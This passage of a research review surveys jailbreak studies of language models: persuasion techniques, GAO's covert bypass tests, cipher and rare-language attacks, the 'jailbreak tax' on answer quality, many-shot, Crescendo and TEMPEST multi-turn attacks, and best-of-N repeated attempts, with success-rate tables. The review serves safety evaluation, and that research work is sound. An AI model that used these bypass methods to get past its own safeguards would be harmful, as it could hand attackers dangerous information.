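| Authority | 4.7% | 95.2% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 0.7% | 100.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Flattery | 99.9% | 99.6% | 19% | 26% |
| Favours | 85.4% | 92.3% | 24% | 31% |
| Time pressure | 47.9% | 77.0% | 54% | 63% |
| What others do | 1.0% | 17.5% | 57% | 76% |
| Shared identity | 29.6% | 54.2% | 23% | 45% |

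In 2025, compliance in the columns without persuasion ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%, even though the request was always for the same drug and the prompts were supposed to be neutral. Incidental wording evidently affected GPT-4o mini's compliance at least as much as deliberate persuasion did. Nobody should therefore rank the techniques by these numbers, and Meincke and colleagues warn against doing so.

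The average gain fell from 39 points to 16, but this doesn't cleanly measure progress because the second study changed the models, the substances, the prompts and the scoring, which now distinguished partial from full compliance. Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the newer models' reasoning and to the easy insult request in the first study. The insults can't explain much of it, because the gain for the drug request alone was 38 points in 2025. Reasoning may well have helped the models resist, since it sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them, but persuasion still worked on average.

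The second study used only substances for which the models, in a pilot, neither always refused nor always complied. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it restricts the result to borderline requests. The result is not evidence that flattery would persuade a model to help with a biological weapon. The three models were also the smaller, cheaper members of their families. Within those limits, the effect appeared again in a later generation of models from three developers, at less than half its original size.

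Meincke and colleagues suggest that models pick up these habits from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that training on human ratings then rewards agreeable answers. This is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

### The GAO's covert tests

Consumer chatbots add filters and account monitoring, which experiments of this kind may not test. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, all four produced information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Two gave information for building and detonating a bomb, and the other two for attacking the electrical grid.

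In every test, the investigators' prompts triggered a safeguard, such as a refusal, the removal of information or the suspension of an account. The investigators then got around it with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". The agency judged the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, a much more demanding check than a keyword list or a language model.

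*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) treats GAO's tests as evidence that a safeguard relies on information the attacker supplies, so someone who is refused can return with a better story about why they are asking. That may be what happened, but GAO's summary of its findings does not name the techniques. The investigators could also have used personas, divided the task into innocent-looking parts or just kept trying, so the tests are only weak evidence about false stories.

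There were only four tests, one for each product. They show that determined investigators could get past each product's safeguards, but they give no success rate and no basis for ranking the products. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned each product to one of the two scenarios and identified it only by a letter in the results.

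The practical harm is also uncertain. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new but says the chatbots put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, researchers would have to give the same task to people who had only a search engine. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

### One weakness or several

These attacks may all work because a model cannot verify who is asking or why. It normally has only the text of the conversation to go on, and an attacker can easily lie. The right answer to many requests depends on the person. For example, a nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about a dangerous dose. A model trained to accept what users say about themselves will help some liars, but training it to ignore those claims would make it turn away real nurses. More refusal training cannot supply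 the missing information, so this weakness should persist in later models.

The explanation fits false stories well but persona prompts rather badly. A DAN prompt mostly describes what the model is supposed to be and includes little about the user. Some variants do make a false claim, for example that the user has switched on a special developer mode. But if no such mode exists, a developer can train the model to always reject the claim without turning away anyone honest. Rejecting every claim to be a nurse would turn away honest users, because some of those claims are true. This difference may help explain why so many persona prompts stopped working while appeals to authority still had some effect in 2026.

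Persuasion does not fit neatly either, because a model with perfect knowledge of its users might have given the same answers. Commitment, where the user asks for something easier first, produced the largest gain in both studies and involves no lie. Flattery doesn't depend on who the user is. Even the appeals to authority and shared identity in the 2026 study could place the expert or relative in an openly imaginary scene, which left the model with no real identity to check.

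A broader explanation is that refusal depends on the text around a request as well as the request. This could account for the effects of personas, persuasion and false stories, as well as the erratic results for neutral wording on GPT-4o mini. It is similar to Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives, and just as hard to refute.

The evidence fits two lasting weaknesses better than one. Models cannot check what users say about themselves, and their refusals also shift with role, tone and earlier turns, even when the user has made no claim to check. The evidence for these shifts is stronger, because the persuasion studies measured them against controls on two generations of models. The inability to check users' claims is hard to doubt in principle, but none of these studies isolated its effect.

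An experiment with verified users could test whether false identity claims, personas and commitment work for the same reason. A provider could give the model a reliable signal of each user's profession and train it to trust only that signal. False identity claims should then stop working, while personas and commitment should work as well as before. If all three lost their effect together, a single explanation would look much stronger.

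Researchers could also compare requests that some people have a good reason to make with requests that a model should refuse no matter who is asking. A model's inability to verify a user's identity can explain failures only on the first kind. Developers could train a model to resist newly written personas and then measure whether it also resists flattery and false credentials. If it does, the attacks probably share a cause, and if not, developers will have to deal with each one separately.

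## Ciphers, rare languages and the quality of jailbroken answers

Role-play and persuasion can work on any model that follows ordinary instructions. Attackers can also write a harmful request in a cipher or translate it into a language with little text online. A model that cannot read the request cannot answer it, even if its refusal training is weak, so these attacks can fail on a small model and succeed on a more capable one.

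For such an attack to work, the model has to understand the request and then fail to refuse it:

success rate = P(understands) × P(answers harmfully, given that it understands)

Greater capability raises the first factor. Refusal training is meant to lower the second, but it may not carry over to a cipher or a rare language. Wei and colleagues described this kind of failure as mismatched generalization.

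### Encodings and ciphers in 2023

On their 32 harmful requests, Wei and colleagues found that a Base64 attack succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. It succeeded only 3% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not read the encoding and gave unclear replies 91% of the time. GPT-4 had similar trouble with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. With that cipher, 62% of its replies were unclear and 16% were harmful. Wei and colleagues predicted that a later model such as GPT-5 might read ROT13 reliably. They also warned that a filter built on a weaker model would miss requests it could not decode.

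Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested more ciphers on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their prompt explained the cipher and gave a few enciphered examples of harmful answers. People checked 50 replies per cipher to see whether they made sense, and GPT-4 judged whether the replies to 199 questions about crime were unsafe. The results in English were:

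| Form of the request | GPT-3.5, sensible | GPT-3.5, unsafe | GPT-4, sensible | GPT-4, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ASCII (a number for each character) | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Caesar (each letter moved three places) | 0% | not measured | 94% | 73.4% |
| Morse code | 0% | not measured | 86% | 55.3% |
| Atbash (the alphabet reversed) | 0% | not measured | 24% | not measured |

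GPT-3.5 looks much safer than GPT-4 in this table mainly because it could not read the ciphers. In ASCII, which GPT-3.5 could partly follow, dividing the unsafe rate by the sensible rate gives about 78% for GPT-3.5 and 68% for GPT-4. These ratios are rough, since the sensible rates are based on 50 replies each, but they don't suggest that GPT-3.5 refused more often when it understood.

A model that can read a cipher is not always vulnerable to it. Claude 2 replied sensibly in ASCII 96% of the time, and none of those replies were unsafe. The three sizes of Llama 2 and the 180-billion-parameter Falcon could hardly use ASCII, so a researcher who tested only those open models would have concluded that the attack did not work.

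The examples in the prompt also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, GPT-4's unsafe rate fell from 68.3% to 2.0% in ASCII, from 73.4% to 25.6% in Caesar and from 55.3% to 39.7% in Morse. With harmful examples in plain English, the rate was only 1.0%. So the ASCII attack needed both the encoding and the harmful examples, while Caesar and Morse had some effect without them.

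### Rare languages in 2023

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages, four of them low-resource. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the replies back and labelled them by hand:

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
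|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the four low-resource languages. No single one of the eight better-resourced languages worked for more than 14% of requests.

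In Hmong, GPT-4 refused fewer than one request in 20. More often it misread the request, named the language or translated the text into English, so its poor grasp of Hmong prevented harmful answers more often than its refusal training did. Yong and colleagues noticed that the harmful answers they got were less detailed than those from an English role-play prompt.

A more capable model was safer in some languages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when requests were translated into Arabic, Korean and Thai with no other change, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 11.3% of them and GPT-4 to 4.1%. Under 2% of ChatGPT's replies were invalid, so it could already read these languages well. GPT-4's extra ability therefore added little risk, and its better refusal training lowered the rate of unsafe answers.

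Translating safety training into low-resource languages may not close the gap. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), such training brought little or no improvement, though the same methods worked in high-resource languages.

### What later tests found

Base64 lost its effect within months. Yong and colleagues tested it for comparison on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and it succeeded on one of the 520 requests. GPT-4 refused nearly all the others. Yuan and colleagues' ciphers worked on that same version, so whatever OpenAI had done about Base64 did not block ciphers in general.

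The claim that refusal training misses well-known encodings does not hold for two frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested six fixed ways of altering a request on both models, including Base64, character ciphers and a role-play template. Out of about 47,000 attempts on each model, a panel of five AI judges confirmed 80 successes on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). The panel saw only the replies that a first automated judge had flagged, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

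The test cannot support Franco's further conclusion that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models, because every alteration was static and most were years old. An attacker can invent a new cipher and explain it in the prompt. Several papers that propose such attacks report that they work better on stronger models. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) found this trend across GPT and Claude models. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024), invented ciphers worked on GPT-4o, while the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash often failed to decode them. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that asking for an enciphered answer helped the attacker only if the model had understood the question.

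*Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of capability, because it compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning helped the model resist a single cipher but made it more vulnerable to several layered together. As recently as September 2026, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported working cipher attacks on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through their ordinary interfaces. Developers have thus dealt with the well-known ciphers, but the underlying weakness appears to remain.

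Translation alone has also become much less effective. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent 47 harmful requests to seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, peaking at 17.4% in isiZulu. Translation into nine languages also produced low harmfulness scores in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026).

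Marx and Dunaiski contrast their result with an 83% rate for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili, which they take from the 2023 multilingual study. This probably overstates the improvement, because the 83% almost certainly comes from trials that combined translation with a jailbreak prompt. That prompt made ChatGPT give unsafe answers 72% of the time even in English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* gives rates between 0.6% and 18% for ChatGPT without that prompt, in English and six other languages. Yong and colleagues' 53% in Zulu is a better baseline, and the drop from it is still large. But the two tests used different requests, and the models in the newer one, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were far from the frontier by 2026.

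Poor translation may hide some of the remaining risk. In longer conversations in isiZulu, Marx and Dunaiski found that the success rate rose from 49% to 62% when native speakers corrected the machine translations and then continued the exchange. They conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. But human testers also raised the rate in English, where nothing was translated, from 73% to 88%, so much of the gain probably came from people adapting to the model's replies.

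Reviews still describe rare languages as a weak point. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a synthesis that found safeguards weaken sharply in low-resource languages and in mixed-language text. But some current research still relies on small models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) ran its main experiments on three open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for frontier systems.

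### How to measure the damage to an answer

A jailbroken model may have to decode a cipher, stay in character or follow pages of strange instructions while it works on the problem. Researchers measure the resulting loss of quality, the jailbreak tax, in two ways:

absolute loss = accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it

relative loss = absolute loss ÷ accuracy without the jailbreak

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the absolute loss is 20 percentage points and the relative loss is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. A fall from 40% to 20% is also 20 points, but the relative loss is 50%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses will get about 25% right, so a fall from 80% to 25% would mean that the model was doing no better than chance, even though the relative loss is only 69%.

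It is very hard to measure how much a jailbreak lowers the quality of answers to harmful requests. Few people are qualified to grade instructions for a weapon, and there is usually no version of the model without refusal training to compare with. The 2024 paper on the StrongREJECT benchmark found that jailbreak techniques lowered scores on ordinary exam questions.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems. They used instructions or further training to make models refuse mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own refusal training, rewording harmless sums to mention things like bombs so that it would refuse them. As a control, they reworded the same sums to mention unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only the questions that the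 model answered correctly in that form.

The eight attacks reduced accuracy by very different amounts. On Llama 3.1 70B, PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers, cut accuracy on primary-school mathematics by about 91%. The model normally got 94% of these problems right, but under PAIR it got fewer than one in ten. An attack that fills the prompt with example answers reduced accuracy very little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Across the attacks, there was no clear link between the success rate and the loss of accuracy.

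Nikolić and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that most attacks reduced the quality of answers by about as much at each size. This was reassuring because it suggested that some jailbreaks would keep making answers worse even as models improved.

### The tax on newer models

About a year later, in May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reached the opposite conclusion about capability. The team applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to five Claude models. Many of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, and others came from professional testers and published papers. The questions came from five benchmarks of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. For every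 jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They did the same without a jailbreak.

Averaged over all jailbreaks and benchmarks, the relative loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. In absolute terms, the loss fell from 20.4 to 7.1 points. The accuracies behind these averages were:

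| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 (max), plain | Opus 4.6 (max), jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to bioweapons) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
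| CloningScenarios (planning of DNA work) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

CloningScenarios accounted for two-thirds of the remaining loss on Opus 4.6, which lost an average of 2.9 points on the other four benchmarks. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on all five than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

On GPQA Diamond, jailbreaks lowered Opus 4.6's score by 15 points under the standard set-up and by 5 at maximum effort. Since the model was the same in both cases, the extra reasoning must have helped it cope with the jailbreaks.

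Much of the improvement seems to come from better decoding. Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and found that success in decoding a question correlated strongly (0.793) with success in answering it. Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The ability to read ciphers, which exposes a model to cipher attacks, therefore also improves the answers an attacker gets. This is only a correlation, and decoding cannot explain the whole trend, because the loss from jailbreaks without ciphers also dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.

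The two studies may disagree about capability because they used different attacks. PAIR and TAP rewrite the request, which can change or drop part of the question, and a stronger target model cannot recover a number that is missing from the prompt. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve the question, at least in some versions, but it may not always have complied. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and encodings, which keep the whole question in the prompt for any model that can extract it. They did not test PAIR or TAP, so the large losses from those attacks might persist on newer models.

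The studies also count failures differently. Nikolić and colleagues excluded questions the model refused, while the Anthropic team calculated accuracy over every question. Refusals and failed decoding therefore add to the jailbreak tax in the newer study, which makes the small loss on Opus 4.6 more striking.

### Where a loss may remain

All the models in the newer study came from Anthropic. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other developers' models but did not test this. They also used harmless multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for harmful requests, and choosing the right option is easier than writing a complete and correct procedure. In the two-step versions of the test, the model received the answer options in plain text even when the question was in cipher. An attacker hiding the subject from a filter could not send those options in plain text. The tax on a long, harmful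 answer could therefore be larger than these scores suggest.

The 7.7% average also includes jailbreaks that differ greatly in practical value. Most of the 28 could not get past Anthropic's current classifier safeguards. Some elaborate ciphers often did, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. However, the most effective attack on the classifiers, which is not a cipher, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%.

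Jailbreaks seem to degrade performance more on longer and more complicated tasks. Across the 28 jailbreaks, the loss tended to rise with the amount of text the jailbreak added. For CloningScenarios, the typical jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens, because the questions contain long procedures that grow when encoded. The added length may explain the large loss on CloningScenarios just as well as the difficulty of the reasoning does.

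Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with an AI agent that had to search for information, delegate work to other agents and write up a result. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, nine of the jailbreaks and 30 biology tasks. The jailbreaks lowered the agent's score by an average of 40% relative to its baseline of 58.6%, compared with a relative reduction of 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. Morse code, which hardly affected the stronger models' answers to single questions, lowered the agent's score by 60.7%. ROT13, which GPT-4 could not use reliably in 2023, lowered it by only 1.7%.

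The 40% estimate is uncertain. When the researchers gave the agent an enciphered task, it decoded the instructions once and did the rest in plain text, which a monitor could read. So they told it to keep working in cipher, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. Full compliance might have lowered the scores further, but a skilled attacker might find a method that lowers them less.

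The loss of capability that jailbreaks caused in weaker models has largely disappeared for single questions that a frontier model can answer from knowledge or fairly short reasoning. It may persist in long agent tasks, planning that involves a lot of text, and attacks that depend on very elaborate ciphers. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this loss when arguing that a system is safe to release, unless they have measured it for the specific model, jailbreak and task.

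## Many examples, many turns, many attempts

Personas and ciphers depend on finding wording that refusal training missed. Three other attacks depend more on quantity. An attacker can fill a prompt with examples of bad behaviour, lead the model towards a harmful answer over several messages, or keep trying until something works.

### Many examples in one prompt

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024 some held a million or more. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this space for a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another. The attacker's real question comes at the end.

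The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. A model that sees several English words paired with French ones will translate the next word. In the same way, each invented answer is evidence that the assistant in this text complies. A few such examples didn't overcome refusal training, but a few hundred did.

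*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested prompts with up to 256 examples on Claude 2.0. Five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently on several kinds of harmful request, and success was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 examples were also enough for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on a milder test, which used yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits. A classifier that detects refusals judged the responses to the harmful requests, so the success rates are only weak evidence of the quality of the answers.

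The growth followed a regular curve, a power law:

−log P(harmful answer) ≈ C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples and P is the probability of a particular harmful answer. The left side is large when that answer is unlikely. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how fast the left side falls as examples are added, and K is the lowest value it can approach. If α were 0.5 and K were zero, four times as many examples would halve the left side. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve for harmless tasks such as general-knowledge questions. This supports the in-context learning explanation and suggests that developers would struggle to remove the weakness without damaging a useful ability.

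The attack tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of success on larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, because they learned faster from the prompt. Anil and colleagues expected the attack to become more effective as models grew, unless developers found a fix.

Anil and colleagues tried several fixes, with mixed results. Ordinary refusal training and training on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples both raised C but left α almost unchanged. Attackers needed a longer prompt, but a long enough one still worked. Changing the prompt before the model read it worked better. Against attacks with 205 examples, placing warnings before and after the text cut the success rate on requests about deception from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. They had not yet measured how much the warnings would harm ordinary use.

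*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) later contradicted the finding about training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of which were many-shot attacks followed by a proper reply. Adding more examples to an attack then helped the attacker much less, and often not at all. In attacks with 48 examples, two AI judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo) found almost no jailbreaks. Removing the hidden markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's also helped defend against the attack.

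The difference may come from the length of the training attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks as long as the ones they tested, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested on attacks with up to 30. A small model that resists an attack with 48 examples might still be jailbroken by one with several hundred.

There is little evidence on newer systems. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still found the attack worth defending against on open-weight and commercial models, and reported a defence that substantially reduces its success. No published re-test appears to cover the proprietary flagship models of 2026. The basic attack requires an API, because consumer products such as ChatGPT don't let users insert invented earlier turns.

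### Many turns in one conversation

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, a jailbreak developed at Microsoft. The user opens with a harmless question related to the subject, then moves towards the goal in small steps, each building on the model's last reply. Crescendo is a longer form of commitment, one of the techniques in the persuasion studies.

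An experiment with Llama 2 70B shows why checking each message alone can fail. The conversation used three messages to try to get the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. When the last message referred back to the word without naming it, the estimated chance of compliance was 99.9%. Without the first message, it was 17.3%. When the last message named the word and the rest of the conversation stayed the same, the chance fell below 1%. The harmful part of the indirect request was in the model's earlier replies, so a filter that reads only the user's latest message would miss it.

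A filter on the answer has a better chance of catching the attack. When the researchers tried ten tasks by hand on Google's Gemini service with Gemini Pro, the model complied with all ten, but two of the answers triggered the service's output filter. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) lists several other defences that track the whole conversation or add up signs of risk as it goes on.

Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack and ran it ten times on each of 50 AdvBench requests. On average, 56.2% of the runs succeeded on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro. GPT-4 wrote the attacks and judged the answers, a second GPT-4 judge reviewed the verdicts, and people checked the highest-scoring responses. The 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 were about equally vulnerable.

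Training a model to resist single harmful prompts did not reliably protect it in longer conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested the automated Crescendo attack on a Llama model trained with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful text. The attack still succeeded 54.2% of the time.

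### The TEMPEST replication

TEMPEST, which Zhou and Arel published in 2025, automates the search for a conversation that jailbreaks the target model. An attacking model runs several conversations in parallel, drops the unpromising ones and changes its approach when the target refuses. The original study reported success rates of 97% on GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B and 100% on GPT-3.5.

In December 2025, Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran it on ten newer models with the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench:

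| Target model | Success rate | Messages sent to the target, per request |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 100% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 7 |
| GLM-4.6 (Zhipu AI) | 99% | 24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 97% | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 (Deep Cogito) | 96% | 33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 78% | 80 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 73% | 80 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 42% | 28 |

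The message counts include conversations that the search abandoned. They also show that the highest success rates are poor evidence about multi-turn attacks. Mistral Large 3 complied with the first message on essentially every request, and Gemma 3 nearly always did, so the extra turns were hardly needed. These models had weak defences against a single well-disguised request. The four more resistant models are better evidence that long, adaptive attacks still work, because the search usually had to continue for many turns against them.

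DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged the answers and was one of the targets. Young therefore had a second judge, Llama Guard 3, check a sample of 500 conversations. The two judges agreed on 78.8% of them, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. DeepSeek called answers harmful more often than Llama Guard 3 did, so the success rates may be somewhat too high.

The study's most interesting result is the drop from 97% on Kimi K2 to 42% on Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Young attributes the drop to the reasoning, but Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking as a separate model with further training, which may explain part of the difference. The study included none of the closed flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

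### Cisco's comparison of proprietary models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five companies for Cisco in May 2026. Cisco sells security products, including some for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the models' own protections are not enough. The team sent 2,006 single prompts to each model and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The success rates for nine of the models were:

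| Target model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

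All five Claude models in the study stayed below 4% on single prompts and reached between 11% and 16% in conversation. The three Amazon models did worse on single prompts than in conversation. Extra turns give an attacker more options, so they should not make a model safer. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different requests and techniques. The gap between single-prompt and conversation results therefore reflects differences between the test sets as well as the effect of conversation. *MultiBreak* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by building single prompts and conversations from the same harmful intents, and it also found that conversations exposed more weaknesses.

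Conley and Chang do not name the judge. They took the success labels from Cisco's own testing process and do not report how much of the labelling people did or how often the labellers agreed. The rates in the table are per attack. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, or nearly five per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success was probably higher than those rates.

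Crescendo-style attacks had the lowest average success rate of the five multi-turn strategies, at 20%, and role-play had the highest, at 30%. By 2026 gradual escalation still worked but was no longer an especially strong method. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast. This fits the Kimi result and is a closer comparison, since Conley and Chang describe reasoning as a single setting.

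The study tested the models through their interfaces, without the extra filters that a finished product may have. Its results show that refusal training on recent proprietary models still fails under repeated attacks, at rates that differ greatly between developers.

### Many attempts

A conversation also gives the attacker several chances, and *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a multi-turn method may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

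1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. With a 1% chance per attempt, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A model that refuses 99% of the time can therefore look safe in a test with one try per request and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. Suppose that one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each request it is still 1%. Whenever p varies between requests, putting the average into the formula gives too high an answer. The ten runs per request that Russinovich and colleagues made on GPT-4 show the size of the error:

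| Attack | Average success per run | Formula's prediction for ten runs | Requests broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 99.4% | 76% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 99.0% | 86% |

Repeating an identical prompt can also produce nearly the same refusal each time. An attacker who learns from each refusal may raise p on later attempts, in which case the formula gives too low an answer.

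Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the effect of repeated attempts by sending many randomly altered versions of the same request. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, and checked every apparent success by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once, 41% after 100 altered versions and 78% after 10,000. If every request had been equally hard, 41% after 100 attempts would have meant practically 100% after 10,000, so some requests were evidently far harder than others. All eight models tested reached at least 50%.

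Both repeating and altering the requests mattered. After 500 attempts, altered requests succeeded 3.5 times as often as unaltered ones on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22 times as often on GPT-4o. But success still depended heavily on luck, since a prompt that worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends checking that the attempts in repeated-attempt tests really differ.

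Hughes and colleagues found that success roughly followed a power law as attempts increased, and from the first 1,000 attempts they could predict the rate after 10,000 to within about 4 percentage points on average. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that this is a clean power law and points out that averaging over requests with different success rates can produce the same pattern. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the chance of success per attempt as an unknown to be estimated. Either way, forecasts are safest close to the range researchers have measured.

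More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers and its errors are independent, it will report a success on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time under a stricter judge. Papers also allow very different numbers of attempts, which makes their reported success rates hard to compare.

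### Whether account monitoring helps

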